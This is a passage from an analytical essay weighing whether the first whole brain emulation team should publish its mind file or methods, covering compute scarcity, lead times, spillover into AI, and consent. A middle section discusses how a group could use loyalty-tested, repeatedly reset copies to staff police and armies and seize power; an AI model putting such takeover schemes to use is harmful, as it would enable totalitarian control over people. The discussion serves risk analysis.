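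Publishing the scanning and translation methods would have the opposite effect. The team alone decides who can be emulated if it keeps them secret, but publication would let any group with enough money, such as a government, a trade union or a religious order, choose an original. At $4 billion a scan, there might be dozens of originals instead of one or two, though ordinary people would still have no chance of being scanned. Publication would also let more engineers work on making scans cheaper. At $40 million a scan, the person who is 10% better would repay the cost after 4,000 copy-years, and employers would have a reason to scan the best people in smaller trades too.

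The choice of whom to emulate would affect more than the job market. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) argues for great care in choosing the first person, because the emulation would keep that person's personality and values. Hanson expected competition to largely determine who was copied most, favoring capable workers who accepted low wages and still valued life when it was hard. Employers would welcome a free file of one such person, regardless of what others thought of that person's politics.

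People with no copies could still gain. Hanson expected total wealth to rise, so someone who owned shares in the firms lending to emulations could lose their wages and still end up richer. That wouldn't help people whose only asset is their ability to work. He favored taxing emulations over banning them, with the money going to those who would otherwise lose out. A government could do this whether or not the first team published, though one owner would be easier to tax than thousands of people running downloaded files.

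### A free file on scarce computers

Hardly anyone who downloaded a published mind file would have enough computing power to run it. The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* describes a Harvard system of 1,144 GPUs as one of the largest academic AI clusters in the world. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, estimates that in May 2026 Meta's Prometheus site had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s, a standard AI chip. The table uses Schons's figure of roughly 20,000 GPUs per emulation. Its last row assumes that the price of computing halves every two years and that both owners keep their spending constant.

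| | Harvard's Kempner cluster | Meta's Prometheus |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,144 | about 760,000 |
| Emulations at human speed, 2026 | 0.06 | 38 |
| Emulations at human speed, 2048 | about 117 | about 78,000 |

In 2026 the company could run 38 people, while the university couldn't run one. The university couldn't easily solve this by running the emulation slowly, because the file wouldn't fit in the cluster's memory. With the mix of chips that the Kempner Institute lists, the GPUs hold about 120 terabytes, while the lowest estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues for a human model is 1,000 terabytes. The other 880 terabytes would have to stay on disk, and reading them once would take about 15 minutes even at a generous terabyte a second. A simulator that updates every synapse each tenth of a millisecond would have to read them 10,000 times to simulate one second of the person's life, which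 would take about 100 days. An event-driven simulator reads a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fired about once a second, it might need only one reading per simulated second, but it would still run nearly 900 times slower than real time.

Universities could pool their computers. UT Austin's *UT Eclipses 5000 GPUs to Increase Dominance in Open Source AI* (2025) reports that the university has more than 5,000 GPUs, so four universities with that many would have enough for one emulation. However, the machines would have to be in one place, because signals take several milliseconds to travel between distant campuses and the simulation updates every tenth of a millisecond. A university could also rent GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, a million-dollar grant would pay for 25 hours of one emulation. That might be enough to test some of the makers' claims, but not to employ the emulation.

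Public supercomputers are a more promising route. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion connections. It ran on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer in Shenzhen, and needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Most of the team work at a university, so academics can already use machines of this size with a government's permission.

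Emulating a real person might take more memory than running that model. One of the team's techniques saves memory by regenerating connections from a formula whenever the simulation needs them. This works because the model's connections are random, but a machine running a scanned person would have to store every one. Researchers also disagree about how many connections a human brain has. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) treats 35 trillion connections as about a tenth of those in the human cortex, which implies about 350 trillion in the cortex alone, three and a half times the number in the Shenzhen model of the whole brain.

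Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that manufacturers had delivered roughly 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide by late 2025, enough to run 750 emulations if the chips did nothing else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind alone may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million of them, enough for 50 to 125 emulations. Publishing a mind file under these conditions would mostly benefit a few companies and governments. If the first team were a small laboratory, it might not be able to afford to compete with them in running its own emulation.

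Cheaper computing would help universities but wouldn't make them equal to companies like Meta. In the table, Harvard goes from none to 117 emulations, but Meta still has more than 660 times as many. The real gap may grow, since Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A laboratory that wants to study memory, or to check what an owner says about an emulation, needs only one copy, so a free file and cheaper computers would give it useful access. But someone who wants to compete for jobs, or to resist a hostile owner, needs a reasonable share of all the computers, which a free file doesn't provide.

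### What a lead could buy

The best-known argument for keeping a lead comes from Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, to be dangerous if developers built it in a hurry. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on their joint work, pointed out that the United States got the nuclear bomb four years before the next country. If a team had the same lead in emulation and could run its researchers at a thousand times human speed, then

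subjective lead = calendar lead × speed of the emulations

4 years × 1,000 = 4,000 years

The emulated researchers could spend that time designing safety measures before any rival caught up. Experimental AI programs would also be easier for them to monitor, because the programs would seem to run slowly. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer.

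Salamon's calculation assumed "a lot of hardware". If the computing power an emulation needs rises in proportion to its speed, one emulated researcher running at a thousand times human speed would need 20 million of today's GPUs, more than the world had in late 2025. If prices halve every two years, that much computing power would cost about $300 million by 2048.

Getting an emulation to run that fast may be harder than paying for it. The machine would have a tenth of a microsecond to finish each step, but Feng and colleagues measured about one microsecond for a single hop across LineShine's network. Their software reduces the problem by using the brain's own delays. An average signal in their model takes about 76 steps to arrive, so the machine has some time to deliver it. But some signals must arrive at the next step, and the neurons that exchange them would have to share a chip. Current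 hardware limits an emulation to about five times human speed, at which a four-year lead amounts to 20 years of emulated time.

Emulated researchers could also run very few experiments in those years. A researcher running at a thousand times human speed would wait 83 subjective years for an AI training run that took a month. The delays would affect mathematics less than work that depends on testing. Hanson also warned that emulations might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, so a project lasting 4,000 years might need a succession of fresh copies, each working from the previous copy's notes.

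The argument also depends on the leader using the time carefully. The nuclear example isn't encouraging. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, and by the first Soviet test in 1949 the Americans had more than a hundred bombs. An emulation company would face pressure from investors as well as rivals.

Theft would shorten the lead too. Klaus Fuchs's spying had shortened the lead in the nuclear example to four years. Safety researchers running at a thousand times human speed would lose 83 subjective years for each month that theft took off the lead. A thief who stole the mind file and had enough computers could end the lead almost immediately.

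AGI may also arrive before the first human emulation, in which case the team would get its lead too late for Salamon's purpose of preparing for AGI. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which collects expert forecasts about computers with subjective experience, includes the view that emulations will come first only if machine learning stalls. Even if AGI comes first, the team could still use its lead to find out whether the emulation stays sane, or to give legislators time to write laws. That work takes months or years, and much of it has to happen at ordinary human speed.

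### How openness shortens a lead

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines what happens when developers publish their code, algorithms and ideas as soon as practical. Much of the analysis also applies to emulation. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them stay close to the leader.

A team that is barely ahead can't pause without risking its lead. Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A team with a year's lead could do this work and still be first, but a team with a month's lead would probably lose to a rival that skipped it. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one will skip it. A narrow lead also rules out safety measures that reduce performance, such as one that makes the system a hundred times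 slower. In emulation, the equivalent might be to observe the first copy for a year before making a second.

How much of its lead the first team would keep depends on what it releases. If it published a mind file, a rival with enough computers could catch up as soon as it had downloaded the file, perhaps within a few weeks. If it published the translation method instead, a rival without a suitable scan would still have to make one, which would probably take a year or more. Releasing only the simulator would hardly change the lead. A team that wanted a year's lead so that it could proceed cautiously could therefore publish its methods and keep the mind file private. This would also widen the choice of originals, so on this point the arguments for access and for a lead support the same policy. The main risk is that a rival might already have a good scan.

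Bostrom thought openness would make one small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, though he noted that the effect depends on what is in short supply. If it is hardware, openness favours whoever owns the computers, mostly existing governments and large companies. If the last missing piece is an idea and everything else is public, a small group could supply it and suddenly be ahead. Emulation could involve both shortages. Neuroscience will probably be the last part finished, so a small laboratory might well discover the translation method, but it would then need a partner with 20,000 GPUs.

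He also worried about power being spread too widely. If some future weapon were cheap to build and very expensive to defend against, having more independent owners of advanced technology would make it more likely that someone would use the weapon. Also, if a country passed laws to protect digital workers from falling wages, the work might move abroad. Once a mind file was public, there would be no small group of owners who could agree to prevent this.

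A team can promise to share the benefits without giving away the technology. Bostrom argued that rivals who expected to benefit even if they lost the race would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. He suggested that developers hold shares in one another and run joint ventures. He also thought a project might benefit from starting open and closing later, though rivals couldn't treat its early openness as a promise to share the final result.

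### One person in every uniform

A team with years to make emulation safe could also use that time to take power. Shulman thought that his superorganisms of loyal copies would be unusually good at taking power. They would start with an economic advantage. An owner could save an emulation when it was rested and interested, run a copy from that saved state for each short task, and then delete the copy. Shulman estimated that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. The owner could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and start the next round from the best one.

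The owner could test loyalty in much the same way, by putting copies through staged temptations and watching their simulated brains. Replacing each copy after a short time would leave it little chance to change its mind. The owner would need only one suitable volunteer, and some people might agree to be copied on these terms. Shulman cited a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

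A government with enough hardware could staff its army, civil service and police with emulated copies of one trusted person, and assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman thought the government could use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

He also described how it could help states keep treaties. Two hostile states would each contribute copies of their own trusted officer to joint inspection teams. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that both states could check for tampering. Regular resets would stop them from carrying military secrets home. The plan requires publishing the inspection software but not the inspectors' mind files.

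In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that loyalty becomes harder to maintain as groups grow, a pattern found in both species and human organisations. Teams and firms, for example, share values more closely than nations do. Even people with identical aims can coordinate badly. Resets also erase what the copies have learned. If one copy spends a year as a tax lawyer and another as a surgeon, the owner may have no way to merge their skills. An owner who keeps resetting copies to one saved version gets a worker who is decent at many jobs but worse at each than a specialist.

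Hanson thought property, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could even agree, before it was created, that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. He expected emulations to form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but saw no particular reason for one of these organisations to take over the world. In his 1994 essay, he had also argued that groups rarely seize power from neighbours they live and work among. For example, if short people tried to kill all the tall people, they would have to wonder which group would be next. He saw more danger in segregating emulations or treating them as property.

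The reply is convincing about a competitive economy, where a firm that kept resetting its staff would lose business to one whose staff learned, but less so about a police state. Guards need loyalty more than new ideas, and a government can pay for inefficiency out of taxes. A team with a long lead would also have few competitors to take advantage of its mistakes. The danger Shulman describes is therefore greatest in the situation that Salamon's argument requires, with plenty of hardware, very fast copies and no rival close behind.

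Publishing the mind file would be a poor defence against such a government. Other states and large companies could run enough copies to resist it, but its own citizens couldn't. The file might also help a second dictatorship, which could test copies of a stranger until it found a way to make them obey. Publishing the methods would give other countries a chance to catch up without supplying a mind that a dictatorship could copy for police work, though a determined dictatorship could eventually scan someone itself.

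### Facts that would decide between them

The value of the first team's lead depends heavily on how fast emulations run, which researchers can measure in mice before anybody emulates a human. If mouse emulations can't run much faster than a living mouse even on specialised chips, a four-year lead gives the team at most a few decades of emulated time, and it gives up much less by publishing. If they run a thousand times faster, the lead allows much more time for safety work, but a hostile first team would also be much more dangerous. A long lead would then be worth having only if outsiders could see how the team was using it.

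How computers are distributed when the first emulation succeeds will matter as much as the technology. Releasing the file would quickly create a balance of power if several independent groups could each run thousands of emulations, but it would do little to restrain the first team or a single government if either controlled most of the suitable machines. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest sites at about 1,037, 946 and 824 megawatts, each owned by a different company. So no single company dominates at present, although all three sites are in the United States.

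Nobody can find out how long copies stay loyal until an emulation exists. Its makers could then give a few willing copies different jobs and check after a year whether they still agreed about what they had all promised to do. If they soon disagreed, a large group could stay united only by resetting its members, which would limit their learning, as Hanson described. If they still agreed after several years, the group could keep both its skills and its unity, and Shulman's warning would deserve more weight.

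Purpose-built AI could make much of this dispute irrelevant. If it does research and police work more cheaply than emulations, a lead in emulation would provide little safety or power, whoever has it. The cost of a scan would then be the main limit on who benefits, because people might still want to be emulated themselves, and a free copy of somebody else wouldn't meet that need.

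## Spillover from emulation research into artificial intelligence

Emulation research might also strengthen the AI that emulations would have to compete with. A laboratory that publishes a discovery about how synapses change during learning informs AI companies as well as neuroscientists. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the record of a meeting in Oxfordshire, mentions a worry that this could speed up AGI without making it safer, and says there was no consensus on the point. One speaker, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart, stressed the need to keep the field's technical insights confidential.

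### Three inputs with two uses

In her talk, Salamon said that emulation needs hardware, brain imaging, and computational neuroscience to interpret the images. She considered the neuroscience the most likely bottleneck and thought extra funding could speed it up. But progress on any of the three would also speed up brain-like AI. She and Shulman left open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more, and by how much.

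Hardware designed for emulation would probably do little for today's AI. Most of an AI chip's speed comes from circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers. An H100, for example, can do about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, but nearly 1,000 trillion at lower precision with these circuits. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, brain simulations can't use them because brain activity is sparse and irregular. An emulation chip would leave them out. Faster memory and faster links between chips would help both kinds of work, but AI companies already spend so heavily on them that an emulation project would add little.

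In imaging, most of the help has gone from AI to emulation research, because AI software now traces the neurons. An AI company has no use for a faster microscope unless it studies brains itself.

Spillover from computational neuroscience could be large. At the 2023 workshop, Mitya Chklovskii of the Simons Foundation proposed treating each neuron as a controller that adjusts itself using feedback from its surroundings. Developers train most AI systems by backpropagation, which sends an error signal back through the network to work out how each connection should change. Chklovskii's neurons would not need this signal, because each could learn from local information. If he is right, emulation teams could use his rule to model neurons, and AI developers might be able to use it to train a network across many chips without passing errors between them. The research most needed for emulation would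 then also be the most useful to AI developers, and a single published paper would serve both groups.

### Why unfinished work might do harm

The 2026 forum post that called a leakproof project implausible builds on this overlap to argue that emulation research is harmful by default. Its author would welcome a finished human emulation, because an emulated person could improve their own abilities and help protect humanity from dangerous AI. The objection is to what the research would produce along the way. The argument has four premises:

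1. Researchers will make partial emulations long before they make a whole one.
2. AI developers can use partial emulations.
3. Teams will fill the gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, which makes a model more capable without making it more human.
4. Most projects will stop partway.

If all four are true, the usual result of an emulation project is stronger AI and no emulation.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The author counts even a simulation of one neuron as a partial emulation if it stays accurate for a long time, and also counts the tools for making one. Some parts of the brain are much easier to measure than others, so researchers will be able to model some functions years before others. Electrical signals, for example, last milliseconds, while changes in a cell's gene activity can take hours or days to affect its behaviour. Even a method that could copy a whole brain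 without any understanding of it could copy a piece of cortex first.

For the second premise, the author imagines a developer taking an emulated mouse cortex, enlarging it many times and training it like any other AI system. Many people could try this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a central estimate of 20,000 GPUs for a human, which implies about 16 for a mouse if computing needs rise in proportion to the number of neurons. But the emulation would have to include the cortex's learning rules. The author agrees that a model of a person that stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model, which developers already have. The danger therefore comes mostly from the learning rules, which a lasting emulation needs.

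The third premise concerns teams that know the wiring but not how each neuron responds. They can let a program adjust the unknown parameters until the model performs a task or matches recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues think that models with few biological assumptions could in theory work well for small animals, where researchers can collect a lot of data. According to the post, it will be much easier in humans to measure how useful a model is than how human it is. A team might end up with a model that resembles a person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverges, because training found a different learning rule from the one people have.

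Experiments with models of flies give this premise mixed support. Brunton's virtual fly walked while connected to a simulation of a worm's wiring, so training can produce competent behaviour even from the wrong animal's nervous system. But Janne Lappalainen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training can also recover real biology. They fixed the wiring of a model of the fly's visual system and trained its other properties so that the model could detect motion. The activity of its neurons then matched the findings of many earlier experiments. With the wiring fixed, there seem to have been few ways to do the task other than the fly's own. A human model would have far more unknown parameters and hardly any recordings to check them against, so the premise is more likely to hold there.

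OpenWorm and Dalrymple's worm project support the fourth premise. But a stalled project can still help emulation if it publishes its work and someone else continues it.

### When an unfinished project is worse than none

The post says that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem would be quite bad, while solving nearly all of it would be great. Suppose that, on an invented scale, a finished human emulation is worth +100. An unfinished one does harm in proportion to its progress, so a project that stops a fifth of the way is worth −4, one that stops halfway −10, and one that stops at 90% −18. If projects stop at random points, the average unfinished one is worth −10, and

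expected value = chance of finishing × 100 − chance of stopping partway × 10

If finishing is worth 100, stopping partway −10 and getting nowhere 0, a project with a 5% chance of finishing, a 65% chance of stopping partway and a 30% chance of getting nowhere has an expected value of 5 − 6.5 = −1.5, so the world would be slightly better off without it. With a 10% chance of finishing and a 60% chance of stopping partway, the expected value rises to +4.

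Publication would give more AI developers access to unfinished work, but it would also let other teams complete it. If openness doubled the harm and raised the chance that somebody finishes from 5% to 10%, the expected benefit minus the harm would be 10 − 12 = −2, about as bad as before.

The table varies the assumptions about AI.

| Assumption | Finished emulation | Average unfinished project | Expected value, 5% chance of finishing | Expected value, 10% chance of finishing |
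|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post's view | +100 | −10 | −1.5 | +4 |
| AI developers gain little from brain research | +100 | −1 | +4.35 | +9.4 |
| AGI arrives first, so emulation helps less | +20 | −10 | −5.5 | −4 |
| Both of these | +20 | −1 | +0.35 | +1.4 |

Whether emulation research does more good than harm depends mainly on how much AI developers would gain from unfinished work. If they would gain little, the research is worth doing even if the chance of success is small and the benefit is modest.

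The example also implies, oddly, that a project that has published 90% of the solution should usually hurry to finish, because it has already done most of the harm. The post's author accepts a similar point. If an AI company had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms, racing to complete an emulation might make sense, because the project could reveal little more.

### A map of the brain's motives

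Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that mapping brains would reduce the risk from AI. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. He thinks the cortex, which belongs to the learning part, runs one large and fairly uniform algorithm that developers would want to copy to make AI more capable. The steering part, which includes the hypothalamus, contains the innate drives behind hunger, loneliness and compassion. Developers trying to build an AI with kind motives would want to understand those drives.

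He thinks a connectome would help much more with the drives than with the learning. The cortex is already well studied, and a map shows the connections at one moment, not how experience changed them. The steering part consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, and he estimates that researchers characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show researchers which groups to study first, though they would still need to do the detailed studies.

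In the debate under the post, the author replied that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations much easier to build, and doubted that research could explain human values without addressing how intelligence works. Byrnes's view of the cortex seems better supported, because researchers have not worked out how a fly learns even from the complete fly maps. But a whole-brain map would include the cortex anyway, and his argument would favour releasing maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem first.

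His argument also gives little support to emulation research in general. He said that if somebody announced emulation research without giving details, he would guess, with low confidence, that it was harmful. He would judge each project by what others could learn from it. By that test, publishing a map of the hypothalamus would be good, but publishing a working theory of how the cortex learns would be bad.

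### Copying without understanding

Emulation might not reveal the brain's algorithms. Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) summarises a Carboncopies workshop at which Randal Koene, the foundation's chairman, and Sandberg concluded that emulation research wouldn't necessarily help AI much, because a team needs to reproduce what neurons do at a low level but doesn't have to explain the larger algorithms. Koene had opened the workshop with the opposite worry, that emulation research might reveal the crucial insight behind superintelligent AI.

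Language models give their conclusion some support. One commenter on the 2026 post observed that developers can already inspect every activation inside these models, but this hasn't led them to a theory of intelligence. Yet companies earn a great deal from language models that nobody fully understands, and a developer who trained an enlarged mouse cortex wouldn't need to understand it to make money from it either.

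Byrnes doubts that copying without understanding is practical. He points out that even the fastest computers can't run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor, while programmers who know the game's logic can run it on almost any computer. If brains are similar, emulation teams will have to discover some of the brain's algorithms to make their models practical to run, and Koene and Sandberg's conclusion will apply only to the kind of emulation that needs the most computation.

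### The record so far

Neuroscience has contributed little to modern AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* classifies 20 major deep learning innovations by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two drew on it directly: the idea of a neural network, from 1958, and convolutional networks, from 1989, which search for the same small pattern across a whole image. Another five had a weak connection, and the other 13 had no significant connection, including backpropagation and the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

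Sometimes the ideas went from AI to neuroscience. In 1988 Richard Sutton published a method that lets a program learn from the difference between one prediction and the next. Nearly a decade later, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine neurons behave in much the same way.

The US government has paid for a test of whether a brain map can improve AI. In 2014 IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, created the MICrONS programme (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) to map a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, as The Scientist's *A Map of the Impossible* recounts. Lab Manager reports that more than 150 researchers worked on it and published their results in ten studies. The programme produced the most detailed wiring diagram of mammalian brain tissue to date. But engineers at Google had published the transformer in 2017, and AI advanced enormously without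 the mouse map.

The post's author concedes that little has transferred so far, but argues that this is because neuroscience has not yet come close to a working model of intelligence, so AI developers have had little to take. That explanation is fair. The lack of transfer so far is good evidence about maps like those already public, but weaker evidence about an emulated mouse that learns, because nobody has ever had one.

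### A company that wants the algorithm

The post cites Flourish as proof that AI developers would use better brain data if they could get it. The funding it mentions matches press reports. Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (April 2026) described talks with investors including Google Ventures and Lux Capital, where Flourish's co-founder Thomas Reardon is a venture partner. The $500 million round in June valued Flourish at $2.5 billion, according to Deutscher, and Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money.

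Flourish wants to build AI that uses much less power, not to emulate anyone. It says that a server-grade graphics card needs about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information. The company plans to buy electron microscopes for its own neuroscience laboratory, which will study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that may be a basic unit of the cortex. One of its neuroscientists, quoted in the post, hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to offer a model for consumer devices that can keep learning as people use it.

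The post is therefore right that there is demand for this kind of knowledge. However, Flourish weakens the case for secrecy because it can collect the data itself. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so Flourish has raised more than the field would spend in a decade at that rate. The post adds that another group, Astera Neuro, has a similar plan and similar funding. If academic laboratories stopped publishing, these groups would lose some free data but keep going. Other emulation researchers would lose the data too, and Flourish would have no obligation to share what it found.

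Lower power use would also have a limited effect on AI. An H100 chip costs about $30,000 and draws about 700 watts, which adds about $2,500 in electricity over five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cutting electricity use tenfold would save less than a tenth of the combined cost, though it would matter more where data centres can't get enough power. An algorithm that needed a tenth of the calculations would be far more valuable, because it would reduce the number of chips needed as well.

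### How many days sooner?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to put a number on spillover, in an appendix that its author says the AI model Claude mostly wrote. It asks how much sooner advanced AI would arrive if somebody put an extra $100 million into emulation:

time saved = neuroscience's share of AI progress × (money spent ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience) × 1 year

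The central estimate for neuroscience's share is 3%. The $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the kinds of neuroscience that study how brains compute. That gives

3% × 7% × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

With the lowest figures the answer is about five hours, and with the highest about four days.

The 3% is partly a judgement based on the list of innovations. The highest estimate comes from another scenario in the memo, in which deep learning stops improving and neuroscience supplies the missing idea. If that has a 20% chance of happening in any decade and would save five years, the average saving is one year per decade, or 10%.

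An average of 0.8 days could also reflect a small chance of a large effect, such as a one-in-2,400 chance of bringing advanced AI forward by five years. The calculation may also be wrong for larger sums. It implies that spending $20 billion on a human emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about five months at the central estimate and about two years at the highest. But by the time anybody had spent that much, AI developers might need the results less, or a nearly complete emulation might be far more useful to them than ordinary neuroscience.

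For the next few years, the low estimate looks about right. AI systems already write software and prove difficult theorems, and their makers have kept improving them without new ideas from neuroscience. The remaining opportunities for neuroscience to contribute are probably in the areas Flourish has chosen, where people still have an advantage: learning continuously, learning from relatively few examples, and using very little power. A well-tested theory of how the mouse cortex learns might help explain how people do this, but a fly map is unlikely to.

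### Before the first human emulation, and after

Until someone emulates a human, researchers can release only maps, recordings and unfinished theories. The post's argument is most relevant at this stage, because AI developers could benefit immediately while the benefits of emulation might never come. But most of this material would probably do little harm. Maps and recordings also do the most to help emulation arrive before a large hardware overhang builds up, so they are worth publishing even if one is fairly pessimistic about AI. A tested learning rule for the mammalian cortex deserves more caution, although emulation researchers would want it just as badly.

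That judgement would change if governments halted AI development. Brain research would probably remain legal, and small groups could look for new learning algorithms without a large data centre. The post's author worries that emulation research would then become hidden AGI research and weaken the ban. Yet the memo's best case for funding emulation also depends on a global moratorium, because otherwise AI will advance faster. The memo puts the chance of a moratorium in which emulations would be useful at about 1%. Under such a moratorium, teams would have the strongest reason both to pursue emulation and to keep their intermediate results private.

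After a successful human emulation, AI developers could learn things from a mind file that they could not learn from a map of the brain. Byrnes's point that a connectome is only a snapshot would no longer apply, because developers could run an emulation for a day and compare every synapse before and after. They could also remove one part at a time to find out which parts matter, or train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. According to the memo, imitation might work cheaply for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but probably would not stay faithful for months. That would be a serious flaw in a copy of a person, but it might not matter to a company that only wanted a capable system.

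Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, raised a related danger at the 2019 workshop. He suggested that some very capable emulations might not be quite human, and that giving up part of their humanity might bring an advantage. A published file would let anyone look for such changes. At the same workshop, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI. He thought it would be easier to start again with an engineered system, and expected such systems to do better.

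If AGI comes first, as the memo predicts, Goertzel is probably right, and publishing a human emulation would add little to AI. The danger is greater if AI has stalled or governments have stopped it, leaving the emulation as the most capable mind anyone can run on a computer. The post expresses the hope that an emulated person would then use this advantage to make the world safer. Publishing the file at once would let AI developers take the same mind apart, and the person might not have time to make the world safer first.

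## What release would mean for the people emulated and for experiments on them

Nobody knows whether an emulation could feel anything. A developer who took a published mind apart to see how it worked might be hurting somebody, and so might a student who ran the file for an evening and then switched it off. People will probably have to decide how to treat the first emulation before they know whether it can feel. A team that keeps the file to itself can revise that decision later, an option it loses by publishing.

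### A file nobody can take back

A publisher can take down its website, but it can't delete the copies other people have downloaded. The file would be small enough for a university or a medium-sized company to keep. Holders who can't afford to run it now can wait until computers are cheaper. A court could order holders to erase it, but it would first have to identify them, and some would be in other countries.

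With enough holders, some abuse is almost certain even if nearly all of them are decent. Suppose 5,000 people or organisations have the file, and each has a 0.1% chance of ever abusing it. Then

chance of at least one abuser = 1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3%

and the average number of abusers is five. With 50 holders, the chance would be about 5%.

The calculation assumes that holders act independently, but the same events would influence many of them. A strict law might deter most potential abusers, while a popular program for tormenting copies might lead dozens of holders to abuse them. Suppose there is an even chance of a strict world, where each holder's risk is 0.02%, and a lax one, where it is 0.18%. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one abuser falls to about 82%, while the chance of many abusers rises.

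The 0.1% figure is invented, and the number of abusers is a poor guide to the amount of harm, because one abuser with a large data centre could run more copies than the other 4,999 holders combined.

### Whose consent would count

The team can ask the original person for consent to publication before the scan, but probably not afterwards, because the scan would likely destroy the brain. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, which draws on an interview with Anders Sandberg, describes this as equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Hanson suggested in 1994 that many of the first people emulated might be cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after death in the hope of reviving them. He advised such people to give explicit permission for emulation. But permission to be revived does not include permission to be published, and nobody could ask these patients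 for it before the scan because they would already be dead.

The emulation would remember having agreed. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey about preserving people for possible revival, one respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still express enthusiasm. The team could therefore learn little from its first "yes", which is almost guaranteed. According to the survey, some supporters of emulation also think that any branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that terminating it would be a death. If they are right, the original can't consent for the copy, just as one twin can't consent for the other. Existing law doesn't settle the matter, and Sandberg told Live Science that contract law would need new rules for cases where one party has been copied.

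A careful team could run one copy for several months, explain what strangers might do with the file, and ask again. The copy might have good reasons to agree, since a company that held the only file could delete it, whereas a published person would be very hard to wipe out. But the copy could consent only for itself, not for later copies. If the team then published the state saved at the moment of agreement, every later copy would start out willing. Any of them might change its mind after a week, but whoever was running it could restart from the file and have a willing copy again.

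Consent to unforeseen uses is harder still. In 1973 engineers began testing image-processing methods on part of a *Playboy* photograph of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, and it was a standard test picture for decades. She had posed for a magazine and could hardly have expected to appear in papers about image compression. Many journals now discourage or ban the picture, and Forsén has said, "It's time I retired from tech," but it is still easy to find. The makers of the fly map also didn't foresee that someone would use their data to play Doom. A consent form can list permitted uses, but after an open release the original person would have no practical way to make strangers follow it.

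Other people have a stake in the decision too. A doctor's mind file would contain patients' secrets, and anyone's would contain a lot about their family and friends. Anyone who downloaded the file could question a copy about these people. Henrietta Lacks's family objected when researchers posted the genome of her cells, but a mind file would expose many more people than a genome does, and in far more detail.

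### Stolen minds and "Lena"

Hanson imagined that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, there could be "millions of illicit copies tortured into working as slaves" in hidden places. He expected this risk to make emulations somewhat paranoid. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in, and might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption. If an emulation were openly released, pirates could get the file without stealing it.

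Hanson's own economics give some reason to doubt the passage as a forecast, so it is best read as a thought experiment about what copying makes possible. A slave needs the same computer as a willing worker, so the slaveholder saves only what the willing worker would demand above the running cost, and competition between copies would make that amount small. Hanson also suspected that ordinary people's values vary enough for employers to find willing workers without torture. Forced labour would be more profitable if there were only one published mind and that person hated the work. The argument about wages doesn't apply to cruelty for its own sake or to experiments that nobody would volunteer for.

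The short story "Lena" (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain. The man scanned, a neurology graduate, agrees to the procedure and at first has some control over the scan's use. People then share the file without his permission, and American courts rule that he has no right to control it. It becomes a standard research tool and a source of cheap labour. Users learn what to tell each new copy to keep it cooperative, and the original man comes to wish all the copies could be deleted.

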